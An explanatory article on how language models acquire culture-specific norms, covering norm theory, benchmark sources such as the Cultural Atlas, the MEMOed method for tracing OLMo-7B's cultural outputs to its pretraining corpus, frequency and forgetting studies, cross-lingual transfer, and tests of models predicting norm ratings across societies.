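# How language models learn culture-specific norms: recall, inference and the data that fine-grained norms need

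## What is a culture-specific norm, and in what ways can a model get one right?

A culture-specific norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation that holds in some cultures and not in others. Diners usually tip in the United States but not in Japan, where a tip implies that the listed price was unfair, according to Scroope's *Japanese Culture*, a country profile on the website Cultural Atlas. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need such norms to answer questions about how to behave at a wedding abroad or how to turn down an invitation. They can get these norms only from text, either the text they were trained on or the text of the question.

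*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 publications on culture in language technology, distinguishes norms from concepts, knowledge and values. A norm is a rule or principle that governs what people do. Concepts include schnitzel and Nowruz. Knowledge includes facts such as that tofu pudding is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. Values are beliefs about what is desirable, which people rank by importance, and they are measured by surveys such as the World Values Survey.

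A test item for Thailand in *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a value differs from a norm. In the item, a colleague has just presented a project plan with several errors. The value is that avoiding offence to others matters, and the norm is that people generally avoid direct criticism, so the fitting answer is to point out the errors indirectly. Someone could hold the same value and still think a blunt correction is kindest. Norms also don't place countries in a single order from permissive to strict. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours in each of 10 situations. The paper stresses that the pattern of differences between societies can change from one behaviour to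 the next.

Some norms are fine-grained, meaning that their right application depends on roles, setting, relationship or the stage of the exchange, so one general rule does not capture them. According to Evason's *Turkish Culture*, people in Turkey generally make an offer several times, and it is often polite to decline at first and accept once the other person insists. The right reply to "would you like some more?" therefore depends on how often the host has already asked. Japan has a related custom for gifts, but refusing one from a person of higher rank is generally rude.

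### Norms as patterns that people complete

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) holds that sanctioning makes behaviour normative. Sanctioning is any utterance or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown or a bit of gossip to a prison sentence. It has to be conventional, which means that people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. It also needs generic scope, so it must apply across a large group of people who are mostly strangers to one another. A family's private way of celebrating birthdays is too narrow in scope to count. The same group's earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), also excludes friends taking turns to pay for dinner, because that practice rests on the history between those particular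 people. A model can get a norm's content right and still get the norm scope wrong, which is the range of people, places and situations to which the norm applies.

The theory models a person as an actor with something like a language model in the head. The actor combines what it observes with relevant memories and predicts how the text would continue, and that prediction is its action. The actor often reaches the prediction by asking three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? In the paper's example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana, so she probably eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. If the banana is replaced with a plate, she doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because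 the network's weights (the numbers set by training) already make eating one very improbable. The theory differs from rational-choice accounts of norms because the actor never maximises a reward.

Norms can be explicit or implicit. People can state an explicit norm as a rule, such as a law or proverb. They cannot state an implicit norm precisely, but they agree on whether particular cases follow it. The standard example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. In Leibo and colleagues' account, newly learned explicit norms are stored in memory and affect behavior only when the actor retrieves them, while implicit norms are learned slowly through repetition and stored in the weights.

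This theory describes people, and it maps more loosely onto models. A model that has read "tipping is not practised in Japan" a thousand times may well hold that explicit rule in its weights, and the theory allows for this, since explicit norms can consolidate into implicit ones. Implicit norms seem harder for a model to learn, because if nobody can state the rule, the model can learn it only from text that shows people keeping or breaking it. The theory also treats the content of norms as largely arbitrary, like wearing black at funerals. If that is right, a model will rarely be able to infer a norm without some evidence about the culture or a similar one.

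### How a norm gets into a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text from the words before it. Anything that helps it predict can affect its weights, including how guests in novels behave and what travel guides advise.

Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce target answers word by word. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. It adjusts the weights to widen the difference between how much the better answer's log-probability has risen since DPO began and how much the worse answer's has. Unlike SFT data, each DPO pair includes a mistake to avoid, such as accepting the Turkish host's first offer.

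In-context learning changes a model's answers without changing its weights, by adding rules or demonstrations (worked examples of the wanted behaviour) to the prompt. A few demonstrations can be enough. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked for sunscreen advice adds culturally relevant recommendations about clothing once the prompt includes explicit guidance on norms. The paper also points out that making cultural knowledge available does not determine which norms apply to a given scenario.

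### The Cultural Atlas

To mark an answer right or wrong, a test needs a documented norm, which is one taken from a written source and treated as correct for the country. Many tests take theirs from the Cultural Atlas, which the Australian public broadcaster SBS, International Education Services and the state agency Multicultural NSW created in 2016, according to its *About* page. It covers over 70 countries, which were added roughly in order of how many people born there live in Australia, according to SBS's *The Cultural Atlas*. Mosaica, which now produces the profiles, says in its *Cultural directory* (2025) that each is more than 10,000 words long, and thanks over 200 community members for interviews and other contributions. According to the Cultural Atlas' *Our Process* page, researchers draft a profile from reputable sources and interviews, community members and academics review it,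 SBS approves it, and readers can send corrections afterwards.

The editors say that a profile is written for an Australian audience and describes a country's dominant culture as a first-generation migrant would probably know it. They ask readers not to use it to form expectations of any individual.

Test builders turn these pages into questions. Arif and colleagues had a language model break the profiles of 75 countries into single norms and write a scenario for each, with one answer that follows the norm and one that violates it. This produced 9,261 scenarios. *CultureForest* (2026) draws 5,378 questions for 53 countries and regions from the same site, and *CCBENCH* (2026) takes its norms for six cultures from Mosaica's health profiles. These tests are therefore less independent than tests built from separate sources would be.

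### Four routes to the same answer

Suppose a user writes, "A colleague in Finland has invited me to dinner at home. What do I do about my shoes?" The right answer is to take them off at the door, as Fulbright Finland advises visiting Americans on its *social visits* page. A model could produce that answer in at least four ways.

A model could recall the norm. Recall, or memorisation, means producing a norm because the model's weights stored it from training text that stated or showed it. That text may have included the Fulbright page, many similar travel blogs, or stories in which Finnish guests walk about in their socks.

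The model could have a general default that happens to fit. It might tell guests in every country to take off their shoes, as a safe courtesy, so its answer would be the same whether or not the question mentioned Finland.

A model could transfer the norm from a similar culture. For example, the Cultural Atlas' *Swedish Culture* lists entering someone's home with shoes on among the things to avoid. If the model has stored little about Finland but a good deal about Sweden, it could apply the Swedish norm to Finland.

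A model could also work out the norm from the prompt. If the user adds that last time there was a row of boots in the hall and the host handed out slippers, a model with no information on Finnish manners could still infer the norm. Transfer and reading the prompt are both inference, because the model reaches a norm that it had not stored as such.

Recall, transfer from Sweden, inference from the slippers and a default can all produce the same answer and get the same score, so telling them apart requires changing the question. Deleting "Finland" but keeping the slippers should change an answer based on recall or transfer, but not one inferred from the slippers. Deleting the slippers but keeping "Finland" should do the reverse. An answer that stays the same when both are deleted looks like a default. Recall and transfer are harder to separate because both start from the country's name. Separating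 them requires a search of the training text, or two similar countries whose norms differ.

Defaults account for many right answers. Arif and colleagues gave their scenarios to three open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) without naming any country, and 40 to 52 percent of the free-text answers still matched the documented norm. Naming the country raised this to between 58 and 75 percent. Much of the higher score could therefore come from answers that don't depend on the country's name, though details of the scenario may also reveal some norms. With no country named, the match rate was 22 to 26 points higher for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. The defaults of larger commercial models also lean toward the United States. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude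 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded by newer versions, to rate scenarios with no society named. For three of the four, the ratings were closest to those the same model gave for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. The ratings were not distinctively close to Americans' own answers in the survey, so the default is the model's own picture of the United States.

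Models also seem to answer some questions correctly without having stored the norm. Each *CultureForest* question rests on three norms, and the study counts a model as holding a norm if it marks the statement true and its negation false. On questions where models held at most one of the three norms, accuracy still rose with model size across the Qwen3.5 family, which random guessing would not explain. The rise may come from inference, or the true-or-false test may miss some of what a model has stored.

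For *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues had crowd workers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", for 104,000 situations from Reddit titles, short stories and an advice column. They trained models including GPT-2, BART and T5 to produce fitting rules, then tested them on situations kept out of training. Human raters scored relevance from 1 to 3. T5 reached 2.78 and the largest GPT-2 2.53, against 1.25 for a random rule and 2.00 for one borrowed from the most similar training situation. The models did generalise to unseen situations, as the paper reports, but most of the ability came from pretraining on ordinary text, since a GPT-2 of the same size trained on the same rules without pretraining scored only 1.37. An unseen situation can also call for a norm the model has already seen, because a rule against hurting people fits thousands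 of situations. The study did not test generalisation across cultures. It was confined to English-speaking North America, and 94 percent of the 137 workers had spent ten years or more in the United States. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) describes early norm collections in general as predominantly Western.

The route matters because each one fails in different cases and needs different data to fix it. Recall fails when too little text covers a norm, as happens with countries that few people write about and norms that nobody spells out. The four commercial models tracked differences between societies better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because people write more explicitly about vulgar conduct. Improving recall requires more text that states or shows the norm.

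A model that relies on a default gives wrong answers where local custom differs from it, and those answers sound just as confident as the right ones. Pairs of examples in which the same situation calls for different conduct in different countries would expose this fault. Adding Finnish examples would not, because the default already gives the right answer for Finland.

Transferring norms from one culture to another fails when the two look alike but have different norms. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire in the survey, and none of the four commercial models recovered the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. The models may lump the two together, or they may have stored too little about either. Data showing where a norm applies and where it doesn't would be useful.

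Reading the prompt fails when the prompt has no cues or misleading ones. The slippers, for example, may only mean that the host has a new carpet. More facts about Finland do little to help a model read such cues; it needs practice on conversations in which the cues point to different conclusions. Fine-grained norms depend heavily on this skill, because a model that recalls the Turkish custom perfectly still has to work out from the conversation whether the host is offering for the first time or the third.

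## How much of a model's cultural output can be traced to its training text?

To tell recall from transfer, researchers have to search the text that a model learned from, and most developers keep that text private. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes the training corpus of its OLMo models along with their weights. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-7B, an early version with 7 billion parameters, to study where the model gets the foods and clothes that it attributes to people from 110 cultures. Foods and clothes aren't norms, but their names make them much easier to search for.

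### The MEMOed method

Li and colleagues call their method MEMOed, for "memorization from pretraining document". A model first completes an unfinished prompt such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat". They sampled 100 completions each with "he", "she" and "my neighbor", or 300 for each culture, and did the same with a prompt about what the neighbour is wearing. A second model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, picked out the foods and garments, which Li and colleagues call symbols. Miso soup and T-shirts are both symbols in this sense.

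The next step is to search the corpus for documents that contain both the symbol and the culture (the country's name or the nationality). Many such documents have little to do with the link between the two. A list of restaurants in London might mention miso soup, Japan and thirty other countries. MEMOed filters these out with a signal-to-noise ratio:

log₂ [ mentions of the culture ÷ (mentions of all other cultures + ε) ]

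Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is 0 when a document mentions the culture as often as all the others combined, and −1 when it mentions the culture half as often. A document with a ratio of 0 or more counts as evidence if the culture and the symbol appear within 2,048 tokens of each other. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and OLMo-7B could process at most 2,048 at once. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, the document counts only if the culture and the symbol are at most two sentences apart. Documents with a ratio below −1 do not count as evidence.

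The contribution score is the number of documents that count divided by the number of documents that contain the symbol. Li and colleagues compute it for each culture for which the model produced the symbol. They convert the scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score lies above the average. They classify a symbol as memorised for a culture if its z-score for that culture is at least 2.6.

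The counts in this example are invented. Suppose OLMo-7B generates "baklava" in text about neighbours from 12 cultures, and 10,000 documents in the corpus mention baklava. One document mentions Turkey six times and other countries twice. Its ratio for Turkey is log₂(6/2), or about 1.6, so it counts if "Turkish" appears within 2,048 tokens of "baklava". Another mentions Turkey three times and other countries five times, which gives −0.7, so it counts only if the two words are within two sentences of each other. A third mentions Turkey twice and other countries ten times, which gives −2.3, so it doesn't count.

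Suppose that 4,000 documents count for Turkey, 600 for Greece and 100 for each of the other ten cultures. The contribution scores are then 0.40, 0.06 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.047 and their standard deviation is 0.107, so Turkey's z-score is (0.40 − 0.047) ÷ 0.107, or 3.3, while Greece's is 0.1. Baklava counts as memorised for Turkey. If the model names baklava when writing about a Greek neighbour, MEMOed treats that as a generalisation from Turkey.

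If 4,000 documents counted for Greece as well, both countries would have a z-score of 2.2, and baklava would not count as memorised for either. The z-score identifies cultures that differ from the rest, so it misses symbols that several cultures share. Even if the model produced a symbol for all 110 cultures, at most 14 of them could reach 2.6. This would be a serious problem for norms such as taking off one's shoes indoors, which is customary in many countries but might not count as memorised for any of them under this kind of test.

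The method also seems to have a gap for symbols that the model produced for exactly six or seven cultures. The largest possible z-score among n values is √(n − 1), which occurs when one value stands out and all the others are equal. That is 2.24 for six cultures and 2.45 for seven, both below the threshold. Li and colleagues have a separate rule for symbols that the model produced for five cultures or fewer, but they describe none for six or seven. A dish in this gap can't count as memorised, even if every document about it concerns a single country. This probably matters little for the broad results, because Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a threshold of 2, which these symbols can reach, and the correlations with corpus frequency hardly changed.

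A separate, much more lenient rule applies to symbols that the model produces for five cultures or fewer. Such a symbol counts as memorised for the culture with the highest contribution score, as long as that score is above 1/110, so a link in 1 percent of the documents is enough. Rare dishes, which the model may produce for only one or two cultures, therefore easily count as memorised.

### What OLMo-7B recalled, and how often

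Li and colleagues sort the links between cultures and symbols into four kinds. The first three roughly match recall, defaults and transfer.

- A memorised association is one that passes the test above, such as miso soup for Japan or pho for Vietnam.
- A diffuse association is a symbol that the model produces for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice or jeans, with no strong link to any of them.
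- In cross-culture generalisation, the model gives one culture a symbol that it memorised for another. An example is a Korean neighbour in a kimono.
- In weak association generalisation, the model produces something vaguer that could derive from a memorised symbol, such as "robe" from kimono or "vegetable and rice" from biryani.

The evidence for the weak kind is thin. Li and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B to define each memorised symbol, then matched the leftover symbols to words in the definitions. A match can show that a kimono is a sort of robe, but the model may have arrived at "robe" without going through "kimono".

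The completions contained 2,370 distinct foods and 1,002 distinct garments. The shares look very different depending on whether one counts distinct symbols or responses:

| Kind of association | Distinct foods | Distinct garments | Food responses | Clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 46% | 26% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | 4% | 11% | 79% | 91% |
| Cross-culture | – | – | 11% | 4% |
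| Weak, from a memorised symbol | 31% | 32% | 5% | 3% |

The 46 percent of food symbols classed as memorised is a share of distinct symbols, so a dish that came up once counts as much as chicken, which came up constantly. It does not mean that nearly half of what the model says about food is recall about the culture in question, because 98 diffuse foods made up 79 percent of the responses. The lenient rule for rare symbols probably also raises the 46 percent. Samples from OLMo-7B mostly contain food and clothing that would suit almost anyone.

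The average is 4 percent, but cultures vary widely. Memorised foods made up 42 percent of the responses for Mexico, almost 30 percent for India, 11.5 percent for China and none for Trinidad. For clothing, only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised symbols.

Li and colleagues compared these results with how often each culture appears in the corpus. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised symbols (0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). Symbols from cultures with more documents about food or clothing also appeared more often in text generated for other cultures (0.72 and 0.76). Text generated for cultures with fewer documents about food contained more symbols from other cultures (−0.52), but there was almost no such relationship for clothing (−0.10). Weak associations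 didn't correlate with the number of memorised symbols.

The more common a diffuse symbol was in the corpus relative to the memorised ones, the more cultures the model produced it for (correlations of 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing). Almost every diffuse garment appears at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised garments do. This suggests that very common words crowd out specific ones the model has memorised, so a generic answer about a culture doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks more specific information.

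The United States is among the most frequent cultures in the corpus, yet about 96 percent of its clothing responses were diffuse and only 3 percent memorised. One explanation is that Americans do wear jeans and T-shirts, which the model also assigns to other cultures. MEMOed can't show whether the model learned that Americans wear jeans or just assigns jeans to every culture.

To check the method, Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the cultures and living in the United States whether particular symbols were emblematic of their culture. MEMOed's results agreed fairly well with their answers, with weighted F1 scores (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food. Some of the disagreements are reasonable. For example, MEMOed counted the business suit as memorised for Japan, where people do wear suits even though the respondents didn't consider them emblematic.

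The cross-culture category is less reliable. The hijab counts as memorised for Iran, so it counts as a generalisation when the model gives one to a neighbour from Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Indonesia, even though the corpus surely also contains plenty of text about hijabs in those countries. Li and colleagues suggest that the model carries a symbol over because the two cultures appear together in documents on a shared topic, and they list the topics for four symbols. The keywords linking Iran and Saudi Arabia for the hijab include "islamic" and "women", which fits this explanation, but those linking Japan and El Salvador for the kimono include "dell" and "laptop", which have no obvious connection to kimonos.

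Some of the 0.67 correlation between corpus frequency and memorisation is built into the method, because MEMOed infers memorisation from the number of documents that link a culture to a symbol. A culture that appears in few documents will tend to get low contribution scores whatever the model has learned. Li and colleagues did not remove documents and retrain the model, or independently check whether it knew that people in Trinidad eat a particular dish. A stronger case that frequency drives recall needs studies that measure the two separately.

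### Frequency and forgetting

Such studies exist for ordinary facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the documents that contain both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the paper reports that the relationship is causal as well as correlational. It also estimated that the models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on "long-tail" facts, which have little support in the training text.

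Model size and frequency seem to work together. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. The topics ranged from ones with millions of publications to ones with fewer than 50. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

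where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. Size and frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation across the four model families, and 74 to 94 percent within single families. The number of publications is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training text, which Smith and colleagues couldn't count.

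The curve is flat at both ends, so frequency matters most where a model gets about half of the material right, and little where it gets nearly all or nearly none of it right. This may explain a finding in *LMEnt* (2025), which trained small models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones, perhaps because models that small are at the bottom of the curve for rare facts. By the same reasoning, the much larger models of late 2026 should recall a good deal about cultures for which OLMo-7B recalled nothing. The order of the cultures may well be similar, but nobody can run MEMOed on those models to check.

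*From Facts to Folklore* (2025) provides some evidence from cultural knowledge too. It tested six models on Bengali terms, divided into five groups by popularity. Accuracy rose with popularity, except that it dipped slightly for the most popular group when the models also received some context.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) investigated why a model might fail to learn something in its training text. They resumed training partly trained OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the original data, adding passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, and some ten times in different wordings. At each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the right completion of sentences about these passages.

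Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. The share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled. If a fact recurs before the last gain has faded, the gains build up until the model can produce the fact. If the gaps between mentions are too long, the gains never build up, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. Li and colleagues use this idea to explain why the model had memorised no symbols for some cultures.

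Chang and colleagues estimated the threshold by extrapolating the forgetting curve to the point where nothing would remain, and they say that the real threshold probably varies between kinds of fact. The 1-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* learned some facts that had appeared no more than ten times in a stretch of training and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times, although frequent facts were still more likely to be retained overall. The wording also seemed to matter, because for frequent facts the model did slightly better when the passages explicitly named both the subject and the answer. If the same holds for norms, a travel guide that states "in Finland, take off your shoes" would teach the norm better than a novel in which "he" leaves "them" by the door, but nobody has tested this.

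Chang and colleagues also found that the 7-billion-parameter model generally forgot passages more slowly when it had seen them in different wordings rather than as exact copies. A model may therefore retain a custom longer if many people describe it in their own words than if a hundred websites copy the same page. Corpus counts of the kind MEMOed uses would not distinguish between these cases.

Early exposure may also affect what a model can learn later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several small models on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about an entity was how often that entity had appeared in the original pretraining data. The models learned facts about frequent entities but often lost them later, and they learned little or nothing about rare ones. If the same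 holds for cultures, a model whose pretraining data barely mentions a country will also be slow to learn its norms from a few extra pages.

### Transfer between languages

A model's training text can contain the same piece of cultural knowledge in more than one language. A Tibetan custom might be common in Tibetan text and nearly absent from English text. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, studied whether a model can use cultural knowledge it learned in one language when it works in another. This differs from transfer between cultures, such as applying a Swedish norm to Finland, because the knowledge is still about the same people.

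Researchers trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on English Wikipedia, with every character outside the Latin alphabet removed. They then continued training it in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian, on text with all Latin characters removed. This kept the languages as separate as possible.

Zhang and colleagues ran the second stage in two versions with the same sentences. In one version, the data included pairs of sentences that were translations of each other, joined together in what they call bridges. In the other, the two halves of each pair were in separate documents, so the model never saw them together. Both versions gave the model the same practice in the new language, so any difference in its answers should come from knowledge transferred through the bridges.

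The test had 276 to 598 multiple-choice questions about each culture, in English and in the local language. For Korean and Chinese culture, the bridges helped in both directions. For Tibetan and Mongolian culture, they clearly helped the model answer in English after it had trained on the local language, but helped much less when it trained on English and answered in the local language. When answering in Tibetan, the model mostly failed to use what it had read about Tibetans in English.

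Zhang and colleagues explain this with a frequency hypothesis, which holds that knowledge transfers between languages more easily the more often it appears in the original language. They estimated the share of documents in each corpus that contained the knowledge needed to answer a question. For Tibetan culture, the share was about 60 times higher in the Tibetan corpus than in the English one, and for Mongolian culture, about 24 times higher in the Mongolian corpus. For Korean and Chinese culture, the two shares were within a factor of two. Individual items also fit the pattern. Items that transferred from English appeared in 9.0 English documents on average, compared with 4.2 for all items. Items that transferred into English appeared in 4.7 documents in the other language, compared with 2.2.

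The comparison of bridges is a proper experiment, but the test of the frequency hypothesis isn't, because Zhang and colleagues didn't vary how often a given fact appeared, and the four languages differ in much besides frequency. The model was also very weak. Its accuracy on the Korean questions in Korean stayed within a few points of 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The asymmetry is plausible and fits what Chang and colleagues found, but a larger model with better English and Tibetan might behave differently.

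If it does hold for larger models, text in a community's own language would be valuable even for users who write in English. For example, much of what Tibetans know about Tibetan manners may exist only in Tibetan.

### Why Japan comes up so often

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) found in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* that models do not simply talk most about the cultures that appear most often in their pretraining text. The researchers wrote 1,320 questions about culture that name no country, such as what values shape family life in a "region/place", and told the model to choose the place. They translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

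Most of the answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. Among the rest, Japan and the United States were the most common. Japan came up more often than the United States for five of the eight models, and the two were tied for one.

To find out when this preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using only English questions. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before that training, the United States was already prominent, but the answers were spread fairly evenly over other countries. Afterwards, most models named more countries in total, but their answers were heavily concentrated on the United States and Japan. The team could also test OLMo partway through this training, and most of the shift had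 happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means the answers are spread perfectly evenly, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 0.84 to 0.63 during supervised fine-tuning and changed little in later stages.

So two versions of a model with the same pretraining can make very different choices. Pretraining frequency may determine which associations a model stores, while later training affects which of them appear in its output. Frequency could still be the cause in later training if the fine-tuning examples mention Japan often, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't search those examples. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that fine-tuning data contain a smaller share of cultural material than pretraining data, so a few examples about one country might have an outsized effect.

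Some of the difference may also come from how the test works. A model before assistant training continues text, so it may name a country because such a sentence usually continues that way, whereas an assistant is following an instruction to choose one. The finding still matters for interpreting MEMOed, because Li and colleagues sampled OLMo-7B before any assistant training. An assistant built on the same model might produce fewer bland answers, or more answers about Japan.

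The study also found evidence for frequency. Across the 24 languages, the models named more countries when the language had a larger share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages (Spearman 0.84). Users who asked in Amharic or Assamese got a narrower range of cultures than those who asked in English.

### Tracing norms of conduct

All of this evidence concerns foods, garments and facts, or which country a model writes about. Applying it to norms of conduct is an extrapolation, and it is safer for some norms than for others. "Don't tip in Japan" is much like a fact because it is short, people state it outright, and it links a country to a searchable word. The frequency findings probably carry over to norms like this.

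They may carry over less well to fine-grained norms. No single word describes declining the first offer of food but accepting the third, and a story can show the custom without mentioning Turkey nearby. A search for "Turkey" near "tea" would find thousands of documents, but few would explain when to accept it. Even searches for names can be unreliable. *LMEnt* points out that a search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the football team. As the searches retrieved more passages per name, the share about the right thing fell to 84 percent for an exact search and to 27 percent for a looser one that included nicknames and ignored capital letters.

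The closest attempt to trace norms themselves is by Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*. They asked OLMo-2-32B to reason step by step about whether an action is permissible, then used OLMoTrace to find word-for-word matches between its answers and its training text. In more than 26,000 English answers, these matches made up only about 3 percent of the tokens. The overlap was nearly the same for right and wrong answers, and it was similarly low in the other five languages they tested. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from its training text instead of reproducing it.

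That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. Someone who has memorised the rule "don't tip in Japan" can phrase it in many ways, and a word-for-word search would miss nearly all of them. Most of a long answer will be new wording even if the verdict at the end is recalled from memory. Low overlap therefore rules out copying, but not recall in the sense used here. Even high overlap wouldn't establish recall, because, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge, a matching document may not have caused the answer.

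Their other finding, that the matching web pages were mostly in the language of the answer, is more informative about culture. For Chinese, Hindi and Russian, the pages also came mostly from the corresponding part of the world. Yet in a separate analysis, the reasoning relied mainly on weighing consequences in five of the six languages. Farid and colleagues infer that models learn the same moral habits from different local sources. But the analysis of reasoning used a different model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and nobody outside the company can search its training text to check whether its reasoning came from local sources. The questions were also about general morality, not etiquette, and much of general morality doesn't vary by country the way tipping or table manners do.

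Researchers can avoid searching the training text by testing norms that it doesn't contain. *Reading the Room* (2026) does this with 48 "silly norms", arbitrary rules such as writing more than 400 words, that a simulated community enforces but never states. A model can't have memorized that this community has a particular rule, so if it comes to follow the rule, it must have learned it from the conversation.

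## Can a model work out a norm that nobody has stated to it?

Invented norms are an extreme case, because a newcomer can learn them only from other people's reactions. Most real norms are less arbitrary, so a model may be able to guess many of them from its general knowledge of people and situations. For example, it can work out that shouting at a job interview is a bad idea even if it has never read that.

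### Predicting how Americans judge behaviour

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how good such guesses are. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. In the United States, 555 participants each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked four models, since replaced by newer ones, to estimate the average American rating. These models had only general training, with none specifically for generating norms.

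| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat, decimals allowed | People it beat, whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

A model beats a person in this table if its estimates are closer to the group average than that person's ratings are. The last column is fairer because participants could only answer in whole numbers. In the paper's abstract, the figure for GPT-4.5 comes from the third column and the other three come from the last.

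The percentages are less impressive than they seem, because the models predicted the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Each average came from about 40 ratings and had a typical standard error of 0.32, so individual ratings of the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Someone who knew the average exactly but reported their own view would usually miss it by more than a point. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard. That may be partly true, but they agree that a better test would ask people to predict the average too.

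Still, the estimates were accurate, and the models can hardly have recalled all of them. The scenarios include every combination of behaviour and situation, and few people can have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. To judge that case, a model has to combine what it knows about the behaviour with what it knows about the situation. It could make fairly accurate estimates just by adding a score for the behaviour to a score for the situation, because belching is less acceptable than drinking water almost anywhere, and a job interview is stricter than one's own room. Strimling and colleagues don't report how well such a sum would predict the ratings.

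Some of the largest errors are in scenarios where a simple sum would fail. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0 on average, while all four models rated it between 1.0 and 1.9. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but as Strimling and colleagues point out, it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the models also rated reading in church far too low, perhaps because they didn't account for people reading hymns and scripture there. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios (correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60). The paper suggests that such errors may mark a limit of learning from text. But GPT-5 rated reading in church too high, and GPT-4.5's worst error, on waving to a friend in one's own room, mostly disappeared in the other three models, so at least some of these errors don't reflect a fixed limit.

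### The same question in 90 societies

A good score for the United States is weak evidence that a model can infer the norms of a society it has read less about. Strimling's group later ran a similar test on the 90-society survey described earlier, with GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eriksson and colleagues report that within the average society, the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. But when they compared societies on one scenario at a time, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised it to at most 0.40.

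One explanation for both results is that the models know a lot about which behaviours suit which situations nearly everywhere, but much less about where societies differ. If societies broadly agree, a model that gave all 90 the same ratings could still do well on the first measure, but it would score nothing on the second. The second measure, on which the models do badly, matters more here because culture-specific norms are the ones on which societies differ.

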